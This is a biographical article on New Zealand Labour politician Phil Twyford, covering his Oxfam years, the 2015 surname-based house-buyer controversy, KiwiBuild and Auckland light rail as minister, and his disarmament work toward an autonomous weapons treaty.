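# Phil Twyford: from journalism and Oxfam to New Zealand's disarmament ministry

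## What did Phil Twyford do before he became a minister?

Phil Twyford is a politician in New Zealand's centre-left Labour Party and has sat in Parliament since 2008. Born in Auckland in 1963, he worked as a journalist and a union organiser, and then for well over a decade at the aid agency Oxfam. He became a minister in October 2017, when Labour returned to government under Jacinda Ardern. The New Zealand Labour Party's *Phil Twyford*, his candidate page for the 2026 election, lists his portfolios in that government as housing, transport, economic development, disarmament and a supporting role in trade. As disarmament minister, he took to Cabinet a policy supporting a treaty on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. He has represented Henderson, in west Auckland, since November 2026.

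New Zealanders elect a single-chamber Parliament every three years, and each voter has two votes. One is for a candidate in the voter's local district, called an electorate, and the candidate with the most votes becomes the electorate MP. The other is for a party, and these party votes determine how many of the 120 or so seats each party should have in total. If a party wins fewer electorates than its share of seats, it makes up the difference with list MPs, taken in order from a ranked list published before the election. Candidates can stand in an electorate and on a party list at the same time, so someone can lose an electorate by a wide margin and still enter Parliament, as Twyford did in 2008.

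Twyford spent nine years as an opposition spokesperson before he became a minister. Ministers are MPs who each hold one or more portfolios, such as transport, take advice from officials and answer to Parliament for the results. Most sit in the Cabinet, where the government takes its main decisions, but some hold portfolios outside it. Opposition parties assign spokespeople, MPs who each follow and challenge a minister's portfolio. Spokespeople have no department or budget. They mostly ask questions, find embarrassing facts and propose laws that the government can usually vote down.

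### Newspapers, a union and the start of Oxfam New Zealand

Published accounts of Twyford's first jobs are brief. Patrick Gower, who profiled new MPs for the New Zealand Herald in January 2009, wrote that Twyford had worked as a union organiser and for the Auckland Star and the Sunday Star, two newspapers that no longer existed by then. Gower did not name the union, and neither does *Hon Phil Twyford*, the New Zealand Labour Party's official biography. It lists politics at Auckland University, journalism, the union and Oxfam, in that order.

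The dates do not quite fit that order. The University of Auckland conferred his Bachelor of Arts in 1999, when he had been at Oxfam for most of a decade. Perhaps he studied first, left for a newsroom and completed the degree later, but neither biography explains the gap. Oxfam New Zealand opened in March 1991, when Twyford was 27, so he probably did most of his newspaper and union work in the 1980s.

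Oxfam New Zealand came out of the collapse of an older charity, CORSO (the Council for the Organisation of Relief Services Overseas). CORSO dated from 1944 and had fifty member organisations by 1967, many of them churches. *Paying the price of the failure to retain legitimacy* (Baskerville, Sutton and Cordery, 2007) traced how it lost public support. During the 1970s its leaders moved from sending relief to attacking the causes of poverty, and then to poverty inside New Zealand, especially among Māori. Robert Muldoon's National government retaliated in 1979 by removing CORSO's tax exemption and ending a grant of $40,000 a year. Donations recovered for a while, partly out of sympathy, then fell after 1985. By 1990 CORSO owed $194,596 more than it owned. Its annual appeal had raised $109,000 of the $300,000 it budgeted for, and it sacked all but two of its staff.

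Baskerville and colleagues plainly dislike the activists who had "captured" the charity, but their figures leave little doubt about its finances. In 1990 many of CORSO's key people left to set up a New Zealand branch of Oxfam, the agency that began in Britain during the Second World War, and many supporters followed. It is unclear whether Twyford was among those who left.

The break also involved Oxfams abroad. The Bodleian Libraries' *Correspondence of the Director and his staff with Oxfam New Zealand* describes files of Oxfam's director in Britain, which include papers from 1987 onwards on disagreements between CORSO and "other Oxfams". The word "other" suggests that CORSO had been considered an Oxfam itself. If so, the new body took over an existing role, which would have been easier than introducing an unknown name into a crowded market.

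Oxfam Aotearoa, as the organisation is now called, started small. Its *Our history* dates the founding to 1 March 1991 and credits "a small group of dedicated New Zealanders", without naming them. The first appeal, for survivors of drought and war in the Horn of Africa, raised a little over $25,000 in a few months. The mountaineer Edmund Hillary and the governor-general, Catherine Tizard, became patrons. Baskerville and colleagues report that income for 1992 reached $611,402, compared with $17 million for World Vision, the Christian agency that dominated the field.

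Twyford was the founding executive director of Oxfam New Zealand. As a candidate in 2005, he told the NZ Herald that he had built the organisation from nothing to an income of $3 million a year, and that this had given him business skills. The figure is his own, but it's plausible, since it means roughly a fivefold rise on 1992. It measures the money raised, not what the money achieved overseas. Nothing in his working life before 2017 involved budgets close to the size of a transport or housing ministry's.

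Twyford's clearest achievement from these years was lobbying against landmines. In September 1999 he recorded a short interview for an oral history of the New Zealand Campaign Against Landmines, which the National Library of New Zealand holds and summarises. He recalled hearing of the campaign through Oxfam and bringing two Cambodians to New Zealand, where their visit affected public opinion. They met the opposition leaders Helen Clark and Jim Anderton, and then the prime minister, Jim Bolger, and the foreign minister, Don McKinnon. According to the library's summary, those meetings led the government to reverse its policy. This is one campaigner's recollection, though, and many other people took part in the campaign. Ministers may also have had other reasons for the change. Even so, the interview shows that he was working on disarmament more than twenty years before he became minister for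 it, and that he was already presenting human evidence directly to decision-makers, a method he would use again.

Oxfam New Zealand pressed the government over landmines, and Oxfam Aotearoa counts among its early work a push for New Zealand to use its turn chairing the UN Security Council to stop the genocide in Rwanda. This campaigning is hard to square with the explanation by Baskerville and colleagues that CORSO's rivals succeeded partly because they stayed out of politics. Donors evidently tolerated some politics, at least when it concerned suffering abroad.

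### Lobbying the World Bank from Washington

Twyford then moved to Washington to run advocacy for Oxfam International, the confederation of national Oxfams. Sources differ on his exact title, and the public record shows only that he started between the 1999 interview and April 2003. Oxfam had opened its Washington office in 1995 to influence the World Bank, the largest provider of development finance, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble. Gower described the job as managing a team that lobbied the World Bank, the IMF, the World Trade Organization and the United Nations on behalf of poor countries.

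Few of his statements from his time in the post are easy to find. The Mail & Guardian's *Money for the war but nothing for the poor* (2003) includes one from the weekend of global financial talks that followed the invasion of Iraq. Twyford said rich countries had quickly found the will and the money to invade, bomb and possibly rebuild Iraq, but were slow to act on poverty. Governments were then falling behind on the Millennium Development Goals, internationally agreed targets for 2015 that included halving the poverty rate and putting every child through primary school.

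Oxfam made the detailed case in two main parts, the first on debt. Its *Debt Relief* (2001) looked at the 22 countries then receiving relief under an IMF and World Bank scheme for heavily indebted poor countries. Three-quarters of them would still spend more than a tenth of government revenue on debt that year, and sixteen would spend more on debt than on their citizens' health. Oxfam concluded that the scheme provided too little relief and asked for everything these countries owed the two lenders to be cancelled. Twyford may not yet have been in Washington when the paper came out.

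The second part was trade. Before the World Trade Organization's meeting at Cancún in September 2003, Oxfam asked ministers to stop agricultural dumping (selling produce abroad for less than it costs to make), protect poor countries' access to affordable medicines, open markets to their exports and drop proposed new rules on foreign investment. Two years later, Twyford told the NZ Herald that European and American subsidies let cotton, milk and sugar reach world markets below cost, which put unsubsidised farmers out of business in New Zealand as well as in developing countries. This was a shrewd argument for a New Zealand audience because it put the country's dairy farmers on the same side as the poor. He also said trade could lift people out of poverty under fairer rules.

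The results were mixed. The Cancún talks ended without an agreement. The campaigners got much of what they wanted on debt in 2005, when the G8 group of large economies backed cancelling all the debt that qualifying countries owed to the IMF and the World Bank. Twyford thought the campaign around that summit, including the Live 8 concerts, had made "pretty good progress". By then he had left Washington, and a worldwide movement of churches, charities and finance ministers was behind the decision, so his own contribution cannot be measured.

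### Two defeats and a seat

Back in Auckland, Twyford became electorate secretary to Helen Clark, who had been prime minister since 1999. He worked in her electorate office, which helped local people with their problems. He also served on Labour's policy council.

In 2005 Twyford stood for Labour in North Shore, a safe National seat held by Wayne Mapp. He lost, and at number 56 he was too low on Labour's list to enter Parliament. In answers to the NZ Herald during the campaign, he mostly defended government policy on childcare and parental leave, but he also said the electorate's worst problem was getting around, after decades of neglect of Auckland's transport.

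Three years later he stood in the same seat and lost to Mapp by 14,574 votes. But Labour had moved him up to 26th on its list, which Gower thought made his election certain, and he entered Parliament as a list MP in the election that put Labour out of office. The new National-led government promised, in the New Zealand Gazette's *Government Policy Announcements* (2008), a binding referendum on whether to keep the voting system under which he was elected, and voters chose to keep it in 2011.

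In his first speech as an MP, Twyford called for a debate on replacing the monarchy with a New Zealand republic, a subject he said politicians had been "far too shy" of. He argued that the country's ties to England would matter less as the make-up of its population changed, and said that when he looked around the most diverse House in its history, the Queen was the last thing on his mind. Labour did not take up the issue, and a republic never became one of his main causes.

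Labour gave him disarmament and arms control as one of his first portfolios, along with Auckland issues and associate roles in foreign affairs and development assistance. Disarmament was familiar work for a former Oxfam lobbyist, but it was not a route to senior positions in a party that had to win back suburban voters. He also needed a more secure seat. Labour's Chris Carter had resigned from Te Atatū, in west Auckland, and Twyford won the seat in November 2011. He was only 33rd on the party list that year, so his place in Parliament depended on winning the electorate.

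He then rose quickly. In February 2013 Labour promoted him to its front bench and made him its housing spokesperson, as the National Library of New Zealand records in its notes to a newspaper cartoon of the winners. He was also transport spokesperson for most of the period up to 2017. He was seventh on Labour's party list by the 2014 election and fifth by 2017.

### Two bills that failed

MPs who are not ministers can propose their own laws, called members' bills, and a ballot decides which of these bills Parliament debates. Twyford had two drawn in his first term.

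Twyford's earlier bill concerned Auckland, where the government was merging the region's eight councils into a single "supercity" after a royal commission. Labour opposed the way the government went about this. The councils' assets included the port and a large block of shares in the airport, and the minister in charge of the merger, Rodney Hide, led ACT, a small party that favours privatisation. Twyford's Local Government (Protection of Auckland Assets) Amendment Bill of 2009 responded to the suspicion that the merger was partly intended to make selling these assets easier. The government's side defeated it at first reading, when Parliament votes on whether to consider a bill at all.

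The outcome was better than the bill's supporters had feared. The new Auckland Council kept the port, and it held its airport shares for more than a decade before selling them. Twyford also had a broader complaint about the merger. In *Promoting social wellbeing in Ak*, a speech to a North Shore conference in November 2009, he said the debate had been all about structures and voting rules and had ignored the royal commission's findings on social wellbeing. He described an arc of poverty across the city's southern, central and western suburbs.

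His other bill, the Depleted Uranium (Prohibition) Bill, came much closer. It would have banned weapons and armour containing depleted uranium from New Zealand. Depleted uranium is the dense metal left after enrichment removes most of the isotope that reactors and bombs need. Armies use it in armour and in armour-piercing shells. On impact it burns and leaves a dust that is chemically toxic and weakly radioactive, although scientists disagree about how much this has harmed people living near old battlefields. Twyford announced the bill on Labour's blog in November 2009. The headline adapted a joke about uranium on an opponent's breath that David Lange, the prime minister who made New Zealand nuclear-free, had told in a famous debate at Oxford.

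The bill would have changed little at home because New Zealand's forces did not use the material. A supporter could argue that the nuclear-free law had also worked largely by example, and that Belgium had already passed a similar ban. The bill was drawn from the ballot in September 2010, but MPs did not debate it until June 2012. The vote was tied, which defeats a motion in New Zealand's Parliament, and the New Zealand Herald attributed the loss to one missing MP in its headline. The result was respectable for an opposition member's bill on a subject remote from most voters, and it suggests that disarmament could draw votes from MPs well beyond Labour.

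### The surnames of Auckland's house buyers

The figures Twyford released in July 2015 drew more attention, and did him more damage, than anything else he did in opposition. Auckland house prices were rising fast, and Labour blamed speculators, including foreign ones. It wanted to stop non-residents from buying existing homes, but no one knew how many such buyers there were because the government did not collect the information.

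Someone had leaked to Labour a list of almost 4,000 house sales handled by one real-estate firm between February and April, about 45 per cent of all Auckland sales in those months. The list gave buyers' names but not their nationality or where they lived. Rob Salmond, who analysed it for the party, estimated how likely a person with each surname was to be of Chinese descent and added up the results, which came to 39.5 per cent of buyers. At the 2013 census, people of Chinese ethnicity made up about 9 per cent of Auckland's population. Twyford took the gap as strong evidence that people living overseas were doing a good deal of the buying.

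The last step is the weak one. A surname can indicate ancestry, but it can't show whether a buyer lives in Shanghai or comes from a family that has lived in Auckland for four generations. The comparison works only if Chinese New Zealanders buy houses at about the same rate as everyone else, and there were good reasons to doubt that. Recent migrants need somewhere to live, and some families prefer property to other investments. One firm's customers also may not resemble the city's buyers as a whole.

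If Chinese Aucklanders bought homes at three times the rate of other residents, they would account for about 23 per cent of purchases even with no foreign buyers. To reach 39.5 per cent, they would have to buy at between six and seven times the rate of others. That is hard to believe, so Twyford probably had grounds to suspect that some money came from abroad. But he could not tell how much, and the 39.5 per cent figure that people remembered counted every Chinese New Zealander who had bought a home as part of the problem.

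That was the main basis for the charge of racism. Headlines on the day of the release included the words "racist", "cynical" and "half-baked", and critics said that Labour had made scapegoats of Chinese buyers. The objection does not depend on Twyford's motives. Someone with a Chinese surname who went to an auction the following weekend could expect other bidders to wonder whether they belonged there, and better statistics would not have helped. Twyford replied that his target was foreign money, not the ethnicity of New Zealanders, and that he had used the best data available because the government refused to gather better. The second point was fair and explains why he lacked a direct measure, but it hardly justifies publishing an ethnic one instead.

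Better data became available after October 2015, when the government began requiring most buyers to state where they were resident for tax. In the first figures, for early 2016, overseas tax residents made up about 3 per cent of buyers nationally and slightly more in Auckland. These figures were imperfect, since a foreign student or temporary worker could count as a local taxpayer, and the new rules may have deterred some overseas buyers before counting began. But they were far lower than Twyford's release had suggested. Labour still went into the 2017 election promising to ban foreign buyers from buying existing homes, with Twyford as the spokesperson who would have to carry out the policy.

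## What did he achieve in housing and transport, and what went wrong?

Twyford became minister of housing and urban development and minister of transport on 26 October 2017, which made him responsible for Labour's largest promises to Auckland. He was to get 100,000 affordable homes built in ten years and start a light rail line to the airport. He fell far short of both goals. KiwiBuild, the housing programme, had finished 230 homes by mid-July 2019, just after its first-year target of 1,000 fell due, and light rail construction had not begun when he left the transport job in November 2020. His changes to planning rules and housing law lasted longer but drew far less attention.

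Labour governed in coalition with New Zealand First, a nationalist party led by Winston Peters, and relied on the Greens for the rest of its majority. Both partners wanted a say over transport but favoured different policies.

### How KiwiBuild was meant to work

Labour first proposed KiwiBuild in 2012. The party planned to spend $2 billion commissioning homes, then sell them and use the proceeds to commission more. Half the homes were to be in Auckland.

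Most of the homes came from private developers. Banks often won't lend on a block of townhouses until the developer has sold some in advance, so a developer without enough early buyers has to wait. The Spinoff's *Is KiwiBuild finally on its last legs* describes two ways the state could shorten the wait. It could buy homes off the plans at a discount and resell them, or promise to buy any still unsold when finished. This promise, called an underwrite, costs the government little if the homes sell, but leaves it with the least popular ones if they don't.

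In return, the developer offered the homes to KiwiBuild buyers at or below a price cap, which for a three-bedroom home was $650,000 in Auckland and Queenstown and $500,000 in most other places. According to *New Zealand’s affordable housing scheme falls short of targets*, from Asia Property Awards, buyers had to be citizens or permanent residents who wanted a first home to live in. They also had to earn no more than $120,000 a year, or $180,000 as a couple, and in most cases keep the home for three years.

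The government aimed for 1,000 KiwiBuild homes in the year to June 2019, 5,000 the next year and 10,000 in the third. That left 84,000 for the remaining seven years, or 12,000 a year. Councils nationwide were then issuing consents for a little over 30,000 new homes a year, so the later KiwiBuild target was equivalent to more than a third of all homes consented.

### What KiwiBuild delivered

On 23 January 2019 Twyford admitted that only about 300 homes would be ready by July. The NZ Herald reported that Peters, the deputy prime minister, still thought 1,000 was achievable. Scoop's *KiwiBuild releases updated figures* lists the housing ministry's figures as 47 homes finished, 236 under construction and 293 due by the end of June.

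Even the reduced target was too high. RNZ (2019) reported 230 completed homes in mid-July. The programme's website listed 286 in October, when the blogger David Farrar asked officials for the monthly totals (*Kiwibuild Statistics*, 2019). In the most recent official count, from May 2025, the state housing agency Kāinga Ora (2025) reported 2,846 homes built and 2,717 sold, with another 879 under construction. After nearly seven years, KiwiBuild had produced less than 3 per cent of the homes Labour promised.

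Twyford's main defence was that it was too early to judge. Eight months into a ten-year programme, he said, thousands more homes were under negotiation. Homes take a long time to get from contract to completion, so the programme could still have recovered from a poor first year. But most of the homes in the pipeline failed to appear. In January 2019 officials counted 10,160 homes as "contracted and committed". By May 2025 Kāinga Ora's total for homes contracted since the start was 3,725. The two counts may not cover quite the same deals, but that can't explain the whole gap. Some agreements fell through. Kāinga Ora's *Cancelled Projects and Pipeline of work* (2025) includes one from October 2018 that the Crown and the developer agreed to cancel in May 2020.

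Rising costs are another explanation. In *Whatever happened to KiwiBuild?*, the mortgage broker Squirrel argued that a 41 per cent rise in building costs between 2019 and 2024 made it almost impossible to build under the price caps. That helps explain why the programme stayed small, but most of the increase came after it had missed its first-year target. Squirrel also argued that the industry lacked capacity, which better explains what happened in 2018. If builders are already busy, a promise to buy their homes is more likely to change who gets them than to increase the number built.

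Demand was also a problem. Early in 2019, fewer than half of the first 62 completed homes had sold. Some were in Wānaka, a resort town where few eligible buyers came forward. Officials had chosen projects partly because developers had them ready, which helped them start quickly but did little to show where first-home buyers wanted to live.

In Scoop's *Auditor-General to investigate KiwiBuild*, Judith Collins, then National's housing spokesperson, made the more serious charge that the government had underwritten houses already under construction. If so, taxpayers were taking on developers' risk without getting extra homes. A KiwiBuild spokesperson replied that Cabinet's mandate allowed such deals where they increased the supply of affordable homes for first-time buyers.

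Auditor-General John Ryan had his auditors examine eight projects and sent Collins the results in a November 2019 letter, published by Scoop (2019). The auditors found that the purchases and underwrites were within Cabinet's approval and the money Parliament had voted, and that neither of the projects she had raised needed further investigation. But they wanted a more formal test of "additionality", meaning whether a deal let new developments start earlier than they otherwise would. The ministry had been leaving that question to due diligence or negotiation.

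So Collins was wrong about the legality, but her doubt about value was reasonable. Some of the 2,846 homes would have been built without KiwiBuild, and nobody knows how many, so the total is better read as an upper limit on the homes it added directly.

The programme at least cost less than its reputation suggests. By May 2025 the Crown had spent $173.7 million on 356 underwritten homes, about $488,000 each, and had resold 228 of them for at least what it paid. It could still lose money on the remaining 128. *Update on the BRD programme* (Jones, 2025) reports that, according to the housing ministry, a campaign to sell 109 homes the Crown had acquired through underwrites drew 23 bids. The top bidder could not get finance and the other offers were too low. Some of those 109 homes may have come from a related scheme, but they show the same difficulty in reselling underwritten homes.

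### The reshuffle and the reset

Jacinda Ardern moved the housing portfolio from Twyford to Megan Woods on 27 June 2019, three days before the first-year deadline. Twyford kept transport and urban development, with urban development becoming a separate portfolio. He also gained economic development, where his duties included approving Rocket Lab's rocket launches.

In September Woods dropped the target of 100,000 homes and did not set another, which amounted to admitting that it could not be met. She lowered the deposit for government-backed home loans to 5 per cent, let groups of friends or relatives buy together, and set aside $400 million for schemes such as shared ownership. Twyford had inherited the target from Labour's years in opposition, but he had been the party's housing spokesperson for more than four of those years and had campaigned on it, so he shares the blame.

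The government did much better with social housing, which it rents to people in serious need. The number of social homes rose by a net 6,293 between October 2017 and October 2020, according to official figures on FYI, a website for information requests. That is more than twice KiwiBuild's total, in less than half the time. For these homes, the state had land, tenants and an established builder in Housing New Zealand, and did not have to find buyers. Twyford shares the credit with Woods and with the previous National-led government, which had begun some of the redevelopment in Auckland.

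### A phone call and a fuel tax

Twyford's first trouble in transport came on 17 May 2018, when he phoned a staff member for about a minute from a plane at Wellington airport after the doors had shut for take-off, which broke civil aviation rules. He apologised and offered to resign, according to RNZ's *Transport Minister stripped of CAA role after phone call on plane*. Ardern declined but moved responsibility for the Civil Aviation Authority to Julie Anne Genter, the associate minister. She explained in a statement on Scoop (2018) that he couldn't oversee an agency that might investigate him.

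The authority investigated and fined him $500 in July. Its director said the call had posed no significant risk to the flight, Newshub reported in *Transport Minister Phil Twyford fined $500 for aircraft cell phone use* (2018). Peters, then acting prime minister, said Twyford would get the responsibility back, and Twyford held it again by the 2019 reshuffle.

He had more success finding money for Auckland's transport. In April 2018 the government and Auckland Council agreed a ten-year, $28 billion programme for the city. Twyford's law allowing regional fuel taxes helped fund it through an Auckland tax of 10 cents a litre, plus sales tax, from July 2018. When light rail stalled in 2020, work was under way on a busway in the eastern suburbs and several smaller projects. The National-led government ended the fuel tax in June 2024.

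### Why light rail never started

Ardern made light rail her first campaign promise as Labour's leader. In August 2017, she said Labour would complete a line from central Auckland to the suburb of Mt Roskill in four years and reach the airport and west Auckland within ten (RNZ, *Labour's Ardern pledges Ak light rail link in 10 years*, 2017). Twyford repeated the four-year estimate before he was sworn in, according to Greater Auckland, a transport advocacy group.

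The programme for Auckland set aside $1.8 billion over ten years to start the project, and ministers hoped this would attract other finance. The NZ Herald reported that later estimates of the cost ranged from $6 billion to $15 billion.

In April 2018 a second possible builder, NZ Infra, offered to finance, design, build, own and operate the line. NZ Infra was a joint venture between New Zealand's sovereign wealth fund, the NZ Super Fund, and the Canadian pension investor CDPQ. The following month, Cabinet put the New Zealand Transport Agency (NZTA) in charge of the business case, and in July NZTA began sounding out the market. It assessed NZ Infra's offer in the second half of the year and turned it down in November, because under government guidelines an unsolicited bid had to be for something the state wasn't already planning to buy. NZ Infra could still enter the later competition like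 any other bidder.

NZ Infra came back to the government in December with a fuller proposal. Twyford met its backers and asked the Ministry of Transport and the Treasury to assess it separately. The ministry's reason for the separate assessment was that NZTA might have a conflict of interest, since NZ Infra proposed to replace it as the lead agency. NZTA then paused its talks with other firms in February 2019.

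By April, a year and a half after Twyford took office, officials were telling him that the government had never endorsed any specific outcomes for the project. Ministers had not decided whether the line was mainly supposed to relieve crowded buses, get people to the airport quickly or open up land for housing. A tram with frequent stops is better for relieving buses and opening up land, while a faster line on its own track is better for airport trips. Until ministers chose, bidders could offer very different railways and each claim to have met the brief.

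According to the Office of the Auditor-General's *Auckland light rail City Centre to Māngere project* (2020), officials wanted to start again with an open competition, which they expected to take 18 months to two years. Twyford thought that was too slow and proposed a "parallel process" of four to six months in which only NZTA and NZ Infra would compete. Cabinet agreed. Twyford knew the choice could damage suppliers' confidence and had listed that risk for his Cabinet colleagues.

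The contest was run more carefully than its critics sometimes suggest. A timeline and evaluation plan in the Ministry of Transport's *Auckland Light Rapid Transit* (2020) show that ministers settled the outcomes they wanted in July 2019. They gave 40 per cent of the weight to access and links with the rest of the network, 30 per cent to urban development, and 15 per cent each to the environment and passengers' experience. Both bids arrived in November, and specialist teams scored them without seeing the prices. The Secretary for Transport, the ministry's chief executive, recommended NZ Infra early in 2020.

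The light rail process stopped after New Zealand First objected to the project's cost and scale and to the Canadian fund's involvement, as RNZ reported in *Auckland light rail process ends after govt fails to reach agreement* (2020). Peters put the cost at $10 billion to $15 billion and predicted a "decade of chaos", according to the NZ Herald. Twyford's draft paper comparing the bids could not proceed to Cabinet. In another paper, the Ministry of Transport's *Auckland Light Rail* (2020), he recommended ending the contest, and on 24 June he announced that the next government would decide.

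Twyford said the governing parties could not agree. That is true of the final step, and an open competition would have faced the same veto. But the promise of trains to Mt Roskill by 2021 could already no longer be met, because the ministry expected construction to begin in 2022 even if Cabinet had chosen a bidder in 2020.

In October 2019, Ardern said NZTA had failed to assess the rival proposal properly, a remark Newshub repeated in *Auckland light rail canned for now* (2020). The Auditor-General's account makes this criticism look unfair, because NZTA had hired the consultants EY and measured the bid against the official guidelines. Those guidelines may have been a poor fit for an offer to take over the whole project, but ministers were responsible for resolving that.

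The Auditor-General criticised the government for mixing up deciding what to build with choosing who would build it. The ministry maintained that the procurement rules did not apply because it was working out policy and wasn't buying anything. Ryan found this hard to reconcile with a contest to choose a partner who would receive large sums of public money. He thought that once the aims were in doubt, it would have been better to stop the process openly, settle the aims and then seek bids. He chose not to open a formal inquiry and took no view on which bid was better. Greater Auckland agreed with him in *Light rail process rebuke* (2020).

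This seems the most convincing explanation, partly because Labour also failed to build a railway after New Zealand First, which had blocked one proposal, left government. Labour won a majority in October 2020, and New Zealand First lost all its seats. Michael Wood took over transport, and the government chose a partly tunnelled line estimated to cost $14.6 billion. Three years later there was still no track. The National-led government cancelled the project after the 2023 election, by which time it had cost about $228 million. Twyford's shortcut, which was supposed to save a year or more, took nearly 13 months and produced no decision.

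### Laws and rules that took effect

Labour's ban on foreign buyers passed in August 2018 and took effect that October. It stopped most people who were neither citizens nor residents from buying existing homes, though Australians and Singaporeans were exempt because of trade agreements. Twyford had campaigned for the ban, most notoriously with the surname figures of 2015, and defended it as housing minister. But David Parker, the associate finance minister, took the bill through Parliament, so the two share responsibility for it.

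The ban reduced foreign buying. In the first quarter of 2018, buyers without citizenship or a resident visa bought about 3 per cent of the homes that changed hands, according to Statistics New Zealand. A year later their share was well under 1 per cent. Any effect on prices is much harder to see. There were too few foreign buyers to drive the national market, and prices soared in 2020 and 2021, when foreign buyers were largely shut out and interest rates were very low. In September 2025 the National-led government announced an exception for holders of investor visas who buy or build homes worth at least $5 million.

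Kāinga Ora was more directly Twyford's work. He wanted one agency to build state houses, assemble land and plan whole neighbourhoods, work previously split between several bodies. The agency opened in October 2019, combining Housing New Zealand, its development subsidiary and the KiwiBuild unit. Twyford was no longer housing minister by then, but he was still urban development minister and oversaw the passage of the Urban Development Act 2020, which gave Kāinga Ora special planning powers for large projects.

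Kāinga Ora became a very large builder and a heavy borrower. It delivered 3,456 new homes in 2024/25, according to the National Party's *Kāinga Ora’s Turnaround Plan is working* (2026). But a 2024 review led by Bill English, a former National prime minister, had concluded that its finances were not sustainable. The housing minister, Chris Bishop, said in Scoop's *Kāinga Ora’s Turnaround Plan Is Working* that its debt had been heading for $29 billion before his government intervened, and that he now expected it to peak at $19.5 billion. Bishop had an interest in making the rescue look dramatic. Most of the borrowing came after Twyford left housing, though he had helped to design an agency with a great many responsibilities.

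He also took two changes for tenants through Parliament. One, passed in late 2017, let the government set minimum standards for heating, insulation and ventilation in rented homes. The other, in force from December 2018, stopped landlords and their agents from charging tenants letting fees.

The 2020 planning rules may turn out to matter most. Twyford had argued since his time in opposition that councils made housing expensive by limiting what people could build. In 2015 he wrote a newspaper article on the subject with Oliver Hartwich, the head of a free-market think tank and an unusual co-author for a Labour housing spokesperson. As urban development minister, he put the argument into the National Policy Statement on Urban Development, which he issued in July 2020 with Parker, by then environment minister.

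It required councils in the largest cities to allow buildings of at least six storeys within walking distance of rapid transit stops and around major centres. It also barred councils in all but the smallest towns from requiring a minimum number of car parks with new buildings, though developers could still provide parking if they thought buyers wanted it. Parking takes up land and money that could go into housing, and on a small site, requiring it can make an apartment block impossible.

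Auckland's experience gives good reason to expect such rules to work. *The impact of upzoning on housing construction in Auckland* (Greenaway-McGrevy and Phillips, 2023) found a large rise in building after the city allowed denser housing across most of its suburbs in 2016, although other economists have disputed how much of it the new zoning caused. That change came before Twyford was a minister. The effect of his own rules is harder to measure, because councils took years to rewrite their plans and Parliament passed another density law in 2021, with support from both Labour and National.

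## What did he do as Minister for Disarmament and Arms Control?

Ardern left Twyford out of the new Cabinet after the October 2020 election. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Ministerial List for Announcement on Monday, 2 November 2020* (2020) lists him as a minister outside Cabinet. He became Minister for Disarmament and Arms Control and Minister of State for Trade and Export Growth, with associate roles in the environment and immigration. He lost the transport, urban development and economic development portfolios.

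Ardern was blunt about the reason, saying in RNZ's *Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern reflects on Cabinet and ministerial appointments* (2020) that expectations around housing "were not met" and that "a price has been paid there". She added that she would not have kept him as a minister unless he still had something to contribute. Housing was a slightly odd explanation, since she had taken that portfolio from him 16 months earlier. The collapse of the light rail contest in June probably contributed too, though she did not mention it.

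Winston Peters had held disarmament together with foreign affairs. Ardern gave foreign affairs to Nanaia Mahuta and disarmament to Twyford, which left him more time for the role. The portfolio has no department of its own, so diplomats at the Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade (MFAT) do the work. According to MFAT (2025), the division that covers disarmament and international security had the equivalent of 36.6 full-time staff in July 2025. The minister speaks for New Zealand at disarmament meetings, chairs an advisory committee created by the 1987 nuclear-free law, and can take proposals to Cabinet. He does not command the Defence Force or choose its weapons. As a small country without nuclear weapons, New Zealand cannot make others disarm. It can draft texts, argue for them and gather votes, but the results are hard to measure.

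Twyford set out his agenda at the University of Canterbury on 31 March 2021, at an event advertised in the Disarmament Security Centre's *Invitation to Event with Hon Phil Twyford* (2021). Nuclear disarmament remained central, as it had been for decades. He added three subjects on which international rules were weak or missing: autonomous weapons, the use of explosive weapons in towns and cities, and outer space.

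### How New Zealand came to support a treaty on autonomous weapons

New Zealand had avoided taking a side on autonomous weapons for years. According to Human Rights Watch, a member of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, Peters had doubts about a ban and officials said they were "in listening mode". In August 2020, campaigners complained in Scoop's *Killer robots growing support for ban but New Zealand's stance remains weak* that the country was "regrettably not among" the growing number of states calling for action. By 2021, about 30 states had called for a ban.

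Twyford spent most of 2021 consulting. He talked to New Zealand's main diplomatic partners, toured universities, addressed a symposium of experts in April and hosted a discussion at Parliament in August with the Red Cross, Human Rights Watch and others. When the Delta variant of Covid-19 arrived, the consultation moved online, with webinars and a session for young people. At the end of September, campaigners presented him with a petition over Zoom. They wanted a ban within New Zealand and support for a treaty, according to Christian World Service's *CWS supports petition to stop killer robots* (2021).

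MFAT also commissioned the polling firm Colmar Brunton to survey 2,000 people. The survey found that 72 per cent opposed the use of autonomous weapons, including 81 per cent of women and 62 per cent of men. Opponents outnumbered supporters in every group by age, ethnicity, region, income and education. This made Twyford's position politically safer, but it was less help with the details of policy, because the result does not show how many opponents would make an exception for a gun that defends a ship from missiles.

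In a lecture at the University of Otago in May, Twyford said the government opposed all autonomous weapons in principle but would have to compromise in practice, while holding to "a line which shouldn't be crossed". Currie (2021) reported on the lecture for the student magazine Critic in *Peace-loving Professor Pans Parliamentarian for Lukewarm Take on KILLER ROBOTS*.

A Cabinet committee approved the policy on 16 November 2021, with Ardern chairing. Neither Mahuta nor the defence minister, Peeni Henare, appears on the list of ministers present, although the Defence Force had taken part in the consultation. Twyford announced the decision on 30 November. RNZ's *Government keen to play lead role in banning and regulating killer robots* (2021) reported that he called the prospect of delegating to machines the decision to take a human life "abhorrent".

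### What Cabinet agreed to

The decision was narrower than the announcement suggested. The Cabinet External Relations and Security Committee's minute, *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021), places these weapons on a spectrum from "existing acceptable systems" to future weapons that would operate completely outside human control. Risk generally rises with autonomy, so ministers wanted different rules for different weapons.

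New Zealand would argue for a legally binding instrument prohibiting autonomous weapons that are not predictable or controllable enough to meet legal or ethical requirements. States could keep other autonomous weapons, but under rules that ensured enough human control or oversight at every stage from design to use. Until a treaty existed, New Zealand would also support guidelines, declarations and other non-binding steps, provided they did not hinder binding rules. It would back better legal reviews, the checks that states are supposed to make before they adopt a new weapon.

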